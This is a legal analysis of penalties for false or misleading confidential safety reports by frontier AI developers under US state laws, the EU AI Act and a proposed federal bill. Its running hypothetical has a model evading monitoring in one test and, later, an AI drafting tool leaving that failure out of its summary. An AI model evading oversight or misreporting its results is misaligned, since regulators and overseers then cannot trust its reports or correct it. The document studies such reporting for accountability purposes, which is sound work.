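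New York and Illinois have a separate penalty for false information in a disclosure statement, a registration document that every large frontier developer must file before operating a model in the state. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. New York's office can charge $1,000 for each day that the company fails to correct false information, and the engrossed Illinois General Assembly text has the same daily rate. The agency can impose this penalty after a hearing, without asking the Attorney General to sue, and there is no good-faith exception.

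The disclosure statement must also contain any other information the agency requires. New York's office might use that power to ask for safety information, such as whether the company has sent a summary of every assessment. A false answer would then also be subject to the daily penalty. A company could object that the legislature intended the form to be a register of owners and contacts, and the list in the act supports that view.

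### When a federal report replaces a state one

The three states let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, once the state agency has designated one. The developer must first declare that it intends to do so. If the federal standard requires the developer to report to a federal agency, section 1001 would apply to a deliberate falsehood in the report.

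The California and New York bans on false statements would still apply, because following the federal standard satisfies only those states' incident-reporting rules. New York also requires the developer to send the state's office a copy of the federal report when filing it. Under Illinois's broader language, a developer that meets a designated federal standard complies with "this Act" to the extent that it meets the standard. A company might claim that this shields it from the Illinois ban on false statements, but it would have difficulty showing that it had met the federal standard if it had lied in its federal report.

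California's act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A contract that forbids a company to discuss classified work might excuse the company from describing that work in a summary, but such a contract probably could not require the company to say something false.

### How California and New York rewrote their bans

California's clause took its final form in the last weeks before the bill passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed amendments dated 5 September 2025 at a hearing on 11 September. Its staff noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

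The legislature added the good-faith exception to the ban, which previously did not excuse a company that made a reasonable mistake. It also made internal-use assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Finally, it raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, so the penalty clause can apply to fewer companies.

Each change is defensible on its own. Risk assessment involves judgement, and a company that faced a penalty for every honest error might keep its summaries vague. The good-faith exception makes it safer to be specific. The combined effect on internal-use summaries is harder to defend, because the legislature removed the outside readers who might have spotted a false summary and also reduced the legal risk of sending one.

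The committee's analysis does not show which group wanted each change. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. Anthropic supported it.

New York's legislature passed a first version of the RAISE Act in 2025, then repealed and replaced it in 2026. The first version prohibited a large developer from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents the act required. The replacement dropped the word "knowingly", so the state no longer has to prove that the company knew its statement was false. It also extended the ban from statements about required documents to any statement about catastrophic risk.

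The replacement made violations easier for the state to prove, but it also dropped the word "omissions" and added California's good-faith exception. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

Dropping "omissions" probably matters less than it seems. A half-truth is still a misleading statement, and omitting a whole assessment still breaches the duty to summarise it. The change protects a developer only where it says nothing about a fact that no other rule required it to mention. For example, an incident report need only contain a "short and plain statement" of what happened, so a developer could leave out much of the background without misleading anyone.

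Illinois passed its law after both states had settled their wording. It adopted the ban and exception they shared and New York's two levels of penalty.

### State crimes of false filing and perjury

The penalties in the AI laws are civil, but a deliberate lie in a confidential submission may be a crime under older state laws, which apply to filings in general and do not mention AI.

New York's law on false filings fits internal-use summaries best. Under section 175.30 of the state's Penal Law, a person commits a misdemeanour by presenting a written document to a public office, knowing that it contains false information and believing that it will become part of the office's records. Section 175.35 makes the offence a felony, with a maximum sentence of four years in prison, if the person also intended to defraud the state. An internal-use summary is a written document that the office will keep,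 and its exemption from public disclosure should make no difference, because the office's records include confidential ones.

Knowledge would be difficult to prove in New York. A summary often passes through a safety team, lawyers and an executive, so the person who submits it may not have seen the test results.

California's equivalent is section 115 of its Penal Code, which makes it a felony, with a maximum sentence of three years, to knowingly offer a false or forged "instrument" for filing in a public office. The word "instrument" suits documents such as deeds, which create or transfer rights. A prosecutor would need to persuade a court that the word also covers a company's summary of its own risk assessments, and a defendant would argue that a summary creates no rights and has no legal effect.

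Perjury is a less likely charge. In all three states it requires an oath, an affirmation or a signed declaration under penalty of perjury, and none of the AI laws requires any of these for a summary or an incident report. The agencies might be able to change that through their forms. New York's office has the clearest power, because the legislature authorised it to adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements. A rule that required a named executive to affirm each summary under penalty of perjury would make lying much riskier for that executive, although it would not address careless errors.

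### Fines in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has two sets of fines for bad information, and the one that applies depends on who receives it.

Under Article 99(5), a company faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, if it gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a national authority or a notified body "in reply to a request". Notified bodies are the organisations that certify certain high-risk AI products. The article matters mainly to companies that make or use AI products in regulated fields such as medical devices and recruitment.

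Under the EU AI Act, frontier developers deal mostly with the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Article 91 allows the Commission to demand the technical documentation that a provider must keep, and any further information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying with the act. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for the reply.

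Article 101 lets the Commission set those fines at up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation.

The Commission must find that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". A provider could therefore be liable if it answered a request with test results from the wrong version of its model because nobody had checked the file, even though no one meant to deceive. Article 101 has no separate good-faith exception, but a provider that took reasonable care would not be negligent, so the difference from the state laws is smaller than it appears from the wording.

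The more significant difference is the word "incomplete", which covers omissions that American law would often not punish. If the Commission asked a provider for every result from its monitoring tests and the provider left out the result of the one test that the model failed, the answer would be incomplete. The Commission would not need to show that the rest of the answer was misleading.

### Information volunteered under the Code of Practice

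The AI Office receives much of its information without requesting it. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to sending the office their safety framework and a report on each model's systemic risks, the act's term for large-scale dangers that the most capable models can pose. The public may see only a summary of these documents.

It is uncertain whether Article 101 covers a false statement in such a report. One clause allows a fine when a provider failed to comply with a request under Article 91, "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". On a broad reading, the words after "or" apply to any information the provider gives the Commission, even if the Commission did not request it. Article 99(5) supports this reading because it expressly limits its fine to information given in reply to a request, and lawmakers left that limit out of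 Article 101.

On a narrow reading, the whole clause is about requests. Article 91 supports this reading because it describes the Article 101 fines where it sets out what a request must contain. EU merger law also supports it. That law lists false information in a merger notification and in reply to a request as separate grounds for a fine, which suggests that EU lawmakers name both when they mean both. A provider could also argue that courts should not stretch an ambiguous clause to punish someone. The narrow reading seems somewhat more likely to succeed, but either is arguable.

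The Commission could avoid the question for some reports, because Article 101 also permits it to fine providers for breaching the act's own obligations. Article 55, for example, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report relevant information about serious incidents without undue delay. A provider that sent a false incident report has arguably not reported the relevant information. Article 55 also requires these providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. A false model report might help to prove that a provider had not done so, but a provider that assessed the risks properly and then misdescribed the results could argue that it had met this duty.

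The Commission can also send an Article 91 request asking the provider to confirm the main claims in its voluntary report. If the provider repeats a false claim in its reply, the fine clearly applies. But unless the Commission makes such requests routinely, officials must first have some reason to ask.

Signing the code may also affect the size of a fine, since the Commission must consider a provider's commitments under the code when setting the amount. The act does not specify whether a broken commitment should increase the fine or an honoured one reduce it.

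### The FRONTIER Act and the confidential reports it leaves out

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of their internal-use assessments every three months, or on another agreed schedule. Frontier developers of any size would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill's main ban on false statements would prohibit a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement, or conveying a false impression, in the normally public transparency report that accompanies a new model. It would not apply to the confidential summaries or the incident reports.

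The bill's clearest civil ban therefore mainly covers company statements that outsiders can already check. It also covers one kind of confidential document. A developer that releases a model under secrecy obligations for security reasons can delay publishing its transparency report if it sends the report to the department instead. The ban would apply to the report even while it remained secret, because it is still a transparency report.

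The ban also combines two overlapping tests. It covers only statements that the developer knew were inaccurate, then excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A statement that the developer knew was inaccurate is rarely made in good faith, so the exception would add little in most cases. It might protect a company that deliberately gave an approximate figure because the exact one would help attackers.

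A second clause would penalise any "material misrepresentation or omission" in the post-assessment reports that very large frontier developers would have to send the department. These are developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over the previous three years. An outside organisation licensed by the department would assess each of them at least every six months. The developer would then have 30 days from receiving the assessment to send the department a report summarising the findings.

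This clause is stricter than the first because it does not require knowledge and has no good-faith exception. The drafters wrote "knowingly" into a neighbouring clause about misrepresentations by the outside assessors, so a court would probably conclude that they left it out for developers on purpose. But a developer would have little to gain from lying in this document, because the assessor sends its own report directly to the department and officials could compare the two.

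Under both clauses, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as another violation. If a false transparency report stayed on a company's website for 30 days, the government could seek $30 million. The company would respond that it made the statement only once, on the day of publication. The bill does not specify whether a false statement remains a violation until someone corrects it. It also sets a penalty of $10,000 a day for false information in a registration statement, ten times the rate in New York.

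Section 1001 would still apply to false statements in internal-use summaries and incident reports. Because the Commerce Department is a federal agency, the jurisdictional problem that protects most state filings would not arise. The bill would also create a federal duty to report, which would make it easier to prosecute a company for concealing an incident. But section 1001 does not punish carelessness, so a careless summary would carry no specific penalty. The government might argue that a false summary breaches the duty to send one, but the bill confines its main ban to transparency reports, which counts against that argument.

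The July bill would have stopped states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including incident reporting and disclosures to a state about catastrophic risk. If that had displaced the state acts, a company that carelessly misinformed a regulator about internal use would no longer have risked a civil penalty of $1 million or more, while one that lied deliberately would have risked a federal conviction instead. States could probably still have prosecuted false filings as crimes, because the bill preserved generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers.

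The bill, which had sponsors from both parties, went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the science committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that one sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, had since revised it. They also reported that Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act and that Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

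None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the state bans on false statements could operate alongside any of them. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, so Section 1001 would cover a developer's deliberate lies to it whether or not the final text included a civil ban. All three would also give the government power to block dangerous models. That would make a criminal case simpler than one based on today's voluntary testing, where prosecutors may struggle to identify a decision that a lie could have influenced. The decision is clearest under the MONITOR Act, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. A false test result in an application could influence that approval.

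### Enforcement so far

The record is short because most of these rules are new. California's ban is less than a year old, and the bans in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect. The EU's AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin fining providers of general-purpose models.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident does not appear to test the ban on false statements, because press reports of the case mention no false confidential submission. By the state's own account, the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so OpenAI had no duty to file an incident report.

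It is unclear whether California has investigated any internal-use summary. The act does not require the Office of Emergency Services to announce that it has questioned a summary or referred one to the Attorney General, and the office's annual report will cover only incidents. If the state challenges a summary and the company corrects it without going to court, the public may never find out.

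## When does a risk report count as false, and who is answerable for it?

Whether a risk report counts as false depends heavily on its wording. Suppose the California developer in the earlier example of a quarterly summary ran 200 monitoring tests, and the model evaded the monitoring in only one, the test that staff suspected was flawed. The table gives five ways the company might report these facts.

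Section 1001 normally does not cover a state filing, so the federal column assumes the company gave the same account to the Commerce Department. Both columns assume that the author knew about the failed test and that it was material.

| What the company tells the agency | Section 1001 | State bans |
|---|---|---|
| "All 200 tests came back clean" | A crime | A violation |
| "The model stayed within its monitoring in 199 tests" | Uncertain; a crime if the context implies that there were no other tests | Probably a violation |
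| "We found no material risk from internal use" | A crime if the author did not believe it | Depends on how carefully the company looked into the failed test |
| Nothing about monitoring tests | No offence unless the company had a legal duty to disclose the result | Possibly a missing summary; a misleading statement only if the report seems complete |
| "No", when an official asks about "significant" evasion | No offence if "no" was true on a reasonable reading of the question | Depends on whether the company's reading was sincere and reasonable |

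No court appears to have interpreted the state bans yet, so these answers rest on rulings about other laws. Two of the main rulings, *United States v. Safavian* (D.C. Circuit, 2008) and *United States v. Harra* (Third Circuit, 2021), interpret section 1001 itself. The others apply only by analogy. *Bronston v. United States* (1973) was about perjury, and the Supreme Court's *Thompson v. United States* (2025) was about false statements meant to influence a bank regulator's handling of a loan. *Omnicare* (2015) and *Macquarie* (2024) were about what companies tell investors. A California judge could use the reasoning in any of these rulings but would not have to follow it.

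### A false number

"All 200 tests came back clean" is an untrue statement of fact. A prosecutor would need the test log and evidence that the author had seen it.

The statement must be untrue, whatever its author believed. *Harra* describes an earlier case in which a man tried to lie to a federal agent about who had paid him. The money had come from an undercover agent, which made his answer accurate, and the Third Circuit reversed his conviction. Similarly, suppose an executive wrote that a model had never evaded the company's monitoring, believing that it had. If engineers later established that the test indicating evasion was broken and no evasion had occurred, the statement would be true even though the executive meant to deceive the agency.

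An explanation in a report can be false, just as a number can. Ashton Ryan, who ran First NBC Bank in New Orleans, signed forms stating that a borrower's accountant had resigned because of overwork, when the accountant had dropped the borrower for failing to supply information. *Ashton J. Ryan, Jr. v. United States of America* (Castaing, 2026) reprints the 2025 ruling in which the Fifth Circuit called these statements literally false. The charge came under 18 U.S.C. § 1005, which covers bank records. A developer would face a similar problem under section 1001 if it blamed a missing test result on staff shortages when a manager had cancelled the test.

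The state bans do not require proof that the author knew a number was wrong. If someone typed 200 instead of 199, the company would have to rely on the good-faith exception, which would be more likely to protect it if a colleague had checked the draft against the log.

### A true but selective account

The sentence "The model stayed within its monitoring in 199 tests" is true, but most readers would assume that there were no other tests.

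In *Bronston*, a lawyer asked a film producer at a bankruptcy hearing whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had held one for about six months. That was true, but he had also held a personal account. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not perjury, because the questioner should have noticed the evasion and asked again. According to the Department of Justice, appeals courts have applied the same defence to section 1001. In one case, a woman truthfully denied having been convicted of any offence on a list, although she had been convicted of a similar offence. The court reversed her conviction for making a false statement.

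The literal-truth defence suits an interview better than a report, because a report has no questioner to follow up. The Supreme Court noted in *Bronston* that fraud law goes further than perjury law in punishing people who create a false impression from selected truths, because they choose and arrange the facts themselves. Whoever writes a quarterly summary also chooses and arranges the facts. The Department of Justice also cites a 1984 case in which a court found an accurate contract figure false under section 1001 because it hid the fraud that had inflated the price.

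*Thompson* lets defendants argue that a statement was misleading but not false. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. After the bank failed, he disputed his bill by telling the government's loan servicer that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan. A jury convicted him under 18 U.S.C. § 1014, which prohibits "any false statement" made to influence certain financial bodies. The lower courts upheld the verdict because his words were at least misleading. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning, because a misleading statement can be true and the statute prohibits only false ones. Under that ruling, a surgeon would not violate section 1014 by truthfully telling a patient "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" when 99 of the patients died, an example the government had accepted at the hearing.

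It is unclear whether the same rule applies to section 1001. Federal Tax Crimes' *Can Misleading but True Statements Be Prosecuted as Criminally False Statements* (2025) raised the question within days of the decision. The defence could reasonably argue that section 1001 does not contain the word "misleading" either, although Congress used it in other parts of the criminal code. The prosecution could reasonably reply that section 1001 covers "fraudulent" statements as well as false ones, and that truths arranged to deceive are fraudulent. A prosecutor could also charge the company with concealment under section 1001 if it had a legal duty to disclose. In *United States v. Anthony Sabaini* (2025), the Seventh Circuit held that *Thompson* is irrelevant to such a charge.

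Even under *Thompson*, a court must read a statement in context. Justice Samuel Alito gave the example of a girl whose mother asks whether she ate all the cookies. If the girl ate twelve and answers "I ate three", her words are literally true but her answer is false, because it implies that she ate only three. Similarly, "199 tests" might be false under the heading "Results of all monitoring tests" and merely misleading in a paragraph of highlights.

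Two appeals courts have since taken this approach to business records. Ryan's bank had to write action plans for its riskiest loans, and in five of them he described a developer's loans as "performing as agreed" and "stable" without mentioning that the bank was covering the developer's payments with new loans. The Fifth Circuit held that, given the purpose of the plans, the statements were false as well as misleading. In *United States of America v. Anne Pramaggiore and Michael F. McClain* (2026), Judge Kirsch rejected a similar defence from a former chief executive and a lobbyist for an Illinois electricity company. The company's contracts described advisory work, but much of the money went to unlisted associates of a politician, some of whom did no work. The Seventh Circuit set aside the convictions for other reasons and allowed a retrial.

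Neither case was about section 1001, and in both the defendants were hiding payments they knew were improper. A developer that left out one doubtful test would be a more sympathetic defendant. But an internal-use summary is meant to inform officials about risk, just as Ryan's plans were meant to inform the bank's board about bad loans, so a court could reason the same way.

The state bans avoid most of this difficulty because they prohibit misleading statements as well as false ones. In *Thompson*, the Supreme Court treated "misleading" as a separate and wider term, which helps the states. The sentence about 199 tests probably violates the state bans unless the company can show that it left out the other test in good faith and for a sound reason.

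### An optimistic judgement

"We found no material risk" is an opinion, and *Omnicare* is the leading case on false opinions. Omnicare, a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The investors sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers misstatements in the documents for a share sale. The Supreme Court held that an opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It identified three situations in which a company could still be liable:

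- the company did not actually hold the opinion
- the opinion contained a false fact, as in "we see no material risk because all 200 tests were clean"
- the company left out facts about how it had formed the opinion, and those facts conflicted with what a reasonable reader would assume.

Courts would probably accept the first two under section 1001, because each involves something untrue. An executive who wrote "no material risk" after telling colleagues that the evasion was real and dangerous would have misstated their own view. Proving that would usually depend on emails or witnesses. The third comes from wording in the Securities Act about omissions that make a statement misleading. Section 1001 has no such wording, so after *Thompson* a prosecutor would struggle to rely on the third.

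The third situation fits the state bans well. The Court's example in *Omnicare* was a company that says its conduct is lawful without consulting a lawyer. An official who reads "no material risk" would similarly assume that someone had investigated any sign of evasion. If nobody had looked at the failed test, the statement would be misleading even if the author believed it.

But the Court also warned that an opinion is not misleading merely because the speaker knew of a fact that weighed against it. Reasonable readers expect a judgement to rest on mixed evidence. A developer would argue that one odd result in 200 is the kind of contrary evidence that experts weigh and set aside. This is a good argument if the tests were noisy and the company had examined the result. It is weaker if the result was a deliberate, multi-step evasion, because one clear success shows that the model is capable of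 evasion even if it did not attempt it in the other tests.

### Silence about the test

Suppose the company describes the model and its internal uses but does not mention monitoring tests. In *Macquarie*, investors complained that a company had not warned them that new limits on sulphur in shipping fuel would hurt its storage business. The Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), the securities rule against misleading statements, but a half-truth can. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake commits a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

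*Safavian* leads to a similar result under section 1001. David Safavian, a senior official at the General Services Administration (GSA), asked its ethics lawyers in 2002 whether he could join the lobbyist Jack Abramoff on a golfing trip to Scotland. He did not tell them that he had been helping Abramoff with two GSA properties. A jury convicted him of concealment, but the D.C. Circuit reversed. Roll Call's *Safavian Ruling Alarms Watchdogs* (2008) reported that ethics officers could only give advice, and the court did not see how a voluntary system could require people to disclose everything relevant. According to Orrick's *Less Isn't Always More* (2019), the court rejected the idea that "once an individual starts talking, he cannot stop". A second jury later convicted Safavian on other grounds.

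A developer that volunteers a report to federal testers is in much the same position as Safavian, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also cannot permit or forbid a release. That may change when officials need answers to make a decision. In *USA vs Gregory Craig*, Justice Department officials asked a lawyer about his contacts with the press to decide whether he had to register as a foreign agent, and he replied to persuade them that he didn't need to. The trial judge held that this distinguished Craig from Safavian and let the case go ahead, but a jury acquitted him in 2019. A developer that answered questions about whether the government should designate its model as a covered frontier model would look more like Craig.

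Leaving information out is riskier in a state filing, because omitting a whole assessment breaches the duty to summarise it. The omission may also make the filing a half-truth, because an official will assume that a document titled, for example, "Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, January to March" covers every assessment from those months.

### An answer to a vague question

Suppose a Commerce Department official asks, "Has the model shown any significant evasion of oversight?" and the company answers "No". Under *Harra*, the prosecution would have to prove that answer false under every reasonable meaning of "significant".

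The defendants in that case were four executives of Wilmington Trust, a Delaware bank that lent money to property developers. Regulators required the bank to report loans that were "past due", but they did not define the term. The bank left out loans that had reached their final repayment date if it planned to extend them and the borrowers were still paying interest. As a result, after the 2008 financial crisis, it reported only $8.5 million of past-due loans, although $296.6 million of loans had reached that date without being fully repaid. A jury convicted all four executives.

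The Third Circuit reversed the false-statement convictions and ordered acquittals on those counts. It held that prosecutors who rely on an ambiguous reporting rule must prove either that their reading is the only reasonable one or that the statement was false under every reasonable reading. The bank's best evidence was a question-and-answer page from another regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which stated that a loan the bank had informally extended was not past due. The charges concerned reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, but the page helped show that those agencies' instructions were ambiguous too.

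The rule applies even if the defendant privately accepted the government's reading and meant to lie. The prosecutor stressed this consequence in the *Statement of U.S. Attorney David C. Weiss* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Delaware). The Third Circuit reasoned that people need fair warning of what the law requires, and that a bad intention cannot make a true statement false. It counted the First, Eighth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits among the courts that had reached similar conclusions.

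A developer could reasonably take "significant evasion" to mean evasion that happened repeatedly, occurred outside a test, or let the model do something harmful. One doubtful test result fits none of these readings, so "no" would be a true answer under each. A jury decides which readings are reasonable, and prosecutors can call experts to show that a phrase has a settled meaning in the industry. That would be difficult here because, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, the field has no agreed method for measuring loss of control.

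An official could avoid the problem by asking a narrower question, such as "In how many tests did your monitoring fail to record an action the model took?" The company would have to answer "one", refuse to answer, or lie.

State law treats a knowingly evasive answer more harshly. An answer that is true on one reading of the official's question can still mislead, and the good-faith exception excuses only a developer that sincerely relied on that reading. An executive who knew the official meant something else could not use the exception.

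### What "summary" and "assessment" leave open

The same arguments about ambiguity apply to the state laws, because their drafters did not define the two words on which internal-use reporting depends.

An "assessment" could be the whole quarter's work, the monitoring tests as a group, or each of the 200 tests. The first two readings require only a general summary of the monitoring results, so the developer can argue that one odd result was a detail. The third requires it to account for the failed test. The first two seem more natural, since a summary that covered hundreds of tests would not summarise much. It is also unclear whether the word covers informal work, such as an engineer spending an afternoon trying to make the model misbehave and sending colleagues a worrying note.

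The term "summary" is just as flexible. A careful reader might expect a summary to mention any result that contradicts its conclusion, but companies routinely summarise by reporting the typical result. Large developers can settle some of these questions in their own favour by defining terms in their published frameworks. If a framework defines an assessment as a review that the safety committee has approved, the company will argue that unfinished work does not count as an assessment.

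*Harra* does not bind a state court in a civil case, but the fair-warning principle behind it extends beyond criminal law. The Third Circuit noted that federal agencies must make their reading of a rule known with "ascertainable certainty" before punishing a private party for breaking it. A developer facing a $1 million penalty would argue under state law that it lacked fair warning, particularly if the state agency had never explained what a summary must contain.

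The agencies could remove much of the doubt by publishing a form. Developers might use it to report the number of tests, the number in which the model evaded monitoring, and any result that their staff had not yet explained. The agencies would need to coordinate, because the Office of Thrift Supervision's web page helped defeat a case about reports to two other agencies. If New York published guidance that let developers leave out unexplained results, a company might cite it in California, where the law uses almost the same words.

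### What good faith excuses

Suppose two engineers examined the failed test before the summary was due, found that the monitoring software had not been switched on, and recorded their reasons for discounting the result. The company then reported no material risk. If a later investigation showed that the engineers were wrong and the model itself had disabled the software, the good-faith exception would probably still apply, because the statement was honest and reasonable when the company made it.

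The exception would not apply if the release was six weeks away and a manager therefore declared the test broken without looking at it. Even if the manager sincerely believed the test was broken, the belief would have had no reasonable basis.

The hardest case is a genuine disagreement among staff, such as when three engineers think the test was flawed and two think the evasion was real. The company can reasonably side with the majority, and the law does not require it to assume the worst. But it could have added one sentence to the summary saying that a test had produced an apparent evasion and that staff were still investigating. Because the summary is confidential, the disclosure would have brought the company little publicity, and officials would have known what to ask about next. A court could therefore accept the company's conclusion as reasonable and still find that it was unreasonable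 to omit the dispute.

### Whose knowledge counts

In the example so far, whoever wrote the summary knew about the failed test. In a large company, the writer may not know, because one engineer may run the test, a policy team may write the summary, and an executive may approve it.

A company is generally liable for crimes its employees commit in their work, so one employee's guilty knowledge can be enough to convict it under section 1001, even if someone else sent the document. Federal law also punishes a person who deliberately causes someone else to commit the prohibited act, and prosecutors used that provision in the Illinois electricity case. A research director who removed the failed test from the results before giving them to an unsuspecting policy team could be guilty, and so could the company.

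The law is less settled when no single employee knew both what the summary said and that it was false. Suppose an engineer knew that the model had evaded monitoring in a test but never saw the summary, while the policy team wrote "all tests came back clean" without knowing about that test. No individual lied, but under the theory of collective knowledge, a court adds together what each employee knew and attributes the total to the company, which would then count as having known that its summary was false.

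The theory's best-known case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the reports the law required. The First Circuit approved an instruction that let the jury add together what different employees knew, reasoning that a company should not escape liability by dividing information among its departments. There was also evidence that bank staff had been indifferent to their reporting duties, so some later courts have read the case as about deliberate blindness.

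Other courts have rejected the theory. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the government accused a contractor of hiding conflicts of interest from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The D.C. Circuit held that a jury could not piece together what innocent employees knew to find that the company had the knowledge required by the False Claims Act, a civil anti-fraud law. That objection should be stronger in a criminal case where the prosecution must prove that someone acted willfully, because combining employees' knowledge can show that a company had the information but cannot easily show that anyone intended to deceive.

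Collective knowledge matters less under the state bans, because the state does not have to prove knowledge. The dispute would instead be about the good-faith exception. The policy team was sincere, so the court would ask whether the company acted reasonably in telling the state that every test was clean without checking with the people who ran the tests. In most cases the answer would be no. A company that had asked every test team for its results and received a false answer from one would have a better defence, although the state would argue that the company is responsible for that team too.

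The state AI laws impose civil penalties on developers, so an employee who misleads the state is not personally liable for those penalties. Section 1001 and the state crimes of false filing, however, apply to individuals.

### What a signature adds

Requiring a named officer to certify a report makes it harder for anyone to claim that someone else was responsible. In New York, internal-use summaries will go to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and has already penalised several companies over false cybersecurity certifications.

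Since 2017 the department has required the companies it licenses to follow cybersecurity rules and certify every year that they comply. In April 2021 it announced a $3 million penalty against National Securities Corporation, which sold insurance and investments. The company had certified that it complied with the rules in 2019, although it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The company settled, so the department did not have to prove in court that anyone had lied.

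The department tightened the rule in 2023. A company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must now sign either a statement that the company materially complied or a written admission that it did not. The company must keep the supporting records for five years. An executive who must choose between the two documents has good reason to ask subordinates what they know, and often to make them sign statements of their own.

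If New York's office used its rule-making power to require a similar certificate for internal-use summaries, the cybersecurity precedent would only partly apply. Whether a company uses multi-factor authentication is a fact an inspector can check, but an officer who certifies that a model poses no material risk is giving an opinion, which raises all the difficulties of *Omnicare*.

Any ambiguity in a report also makes its certificate ambiguous. One of the Wilmington Trust executives faced additional charges of falsely certifying the bank's financial reports, and those charges depended on the same disputed figures for past-due loans. Naming an individual does not guarantee a conviction either; a jury acquitted a Boeing pilot accused of misleading the aviation regulator.

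A certificate would be more useful if it covered facts about the process. An officer could confirm that the summary lists every assessment the company completed that quarter, that someone asked each test team for unexplained results, and that the company has kept the logs. Each of those statements is either true or false, and the officer can check which before signing.

### When an AI system drafts the report

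Developers already use AI systems to write and summarise documents, and they are likely to use them for quarterly summaries of hundreds of test logs. Suppose the company gives an AI system the logs of all 200 tests and asks for a two-page summary. The system leaves out the failed test and writes that the model stayed within its monitoring throughout. No employee has read the failed test's log. A manager checks that the draft is clear and sends it to the state.

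If the company had sent the same document to a federal agency, it probably would not have committed a crime under section 1001, because no person knew the statement was false. The theory of collective knowledge does not help the prosecution, because it combines what different employees know, and no employee knew of the failed test. Courts usually attribute to a company the knowledge of the people who act for it, and an AI system is not a legal person. A prosecutor might still argue that the company "knew" whatever its AI system had processed, but a judge would more likely treat the system's output like that of any other software. An unread log on a company server has not traditionally counted as knowledge.

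Prosecutors would have a better case against an executive who deliberately avoided learning about the test, for example by telling the system to leave out anything alarming.

Under the state bans, the company made a false statement by sending the draft as its own, and the dispute would again be about the good-faith exception. The manager was sincere, but whether the company acted reasonably would depend on what it knew about the system's reliability and how it had checked the work. The company could make a serious case that it had been careful if it had compared the draft's totals with the logs, or had an engineer read every log that the testing software had marked as a failure, but not if it had checked only the prose.

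If the company used the model under test to summarise the model's test results, it would be relying on a system that it was testing for deception. A court might well find that unreasonable if no human checked the summary, particularly since the company ran the tests because it thought the model might try to evade oversight.

Officer certification would deal with part of this problem. The state could require an officer to confirm that a named employee had compared the draft with the test results. If nobody had, the officer could not truthfully sign, even if everyone at the company believed the AI system's summary was accurate.

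## How have false reports to regulators come to light in other industries?

No government is known to have penalised a frontier AI developer for a false confidential submission, so evidence of how such a submission might be discovered has to come from other industries. The table covers six companies that gave regulators false or incomplete information.

| Company and regulator | What it told the regulator | Could the public see it? | What exposed it | How long that took | What the company paid |
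|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: US road safety agency, California agencies | An account of a crash that left out the dragging of a pedestrian | The federal agency publishes crash reports, but the briefings were private | The car's own video | Hours for the federal agency, four days for the public | About $2.1 million |
| Volkswagen: US and California environmental agencies | Its diesel cars met emissions limits | The claim was public, but the cheating software was secret | University researchers | About six years, then 18 months until the company confessed | $4.3 billion in penalties |
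| Boeing: US aviation agency | An incomplete account of flight-control software | No | Investigations of two fatal crashes | About two years | Over $2.5 billion, then a further $1.1 billion, both including compensation |
| Ranbaxy: US drug agency | False dates for drug tests | No | A former employee's tip, then an investigation | Eight years from tip to guilty plea | $500 million |
| Facebook: European Commission | It could not reliably match WhatsApp users to Facebook accounts | No | WhatsApp's new terms of service | Two years | €110 million |
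| TikTok: UK media regulator | Wrong figures on parental controls | Not when TikTok sent them | TikTok's own correction | Three months | £1.875 million |

### A crash report that left out the worst part

Cruise's report is the closest parallel to an AI developer's incident report, because Cruise was a technology company that had to send a regulator a short written account of harm involving its own software. On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

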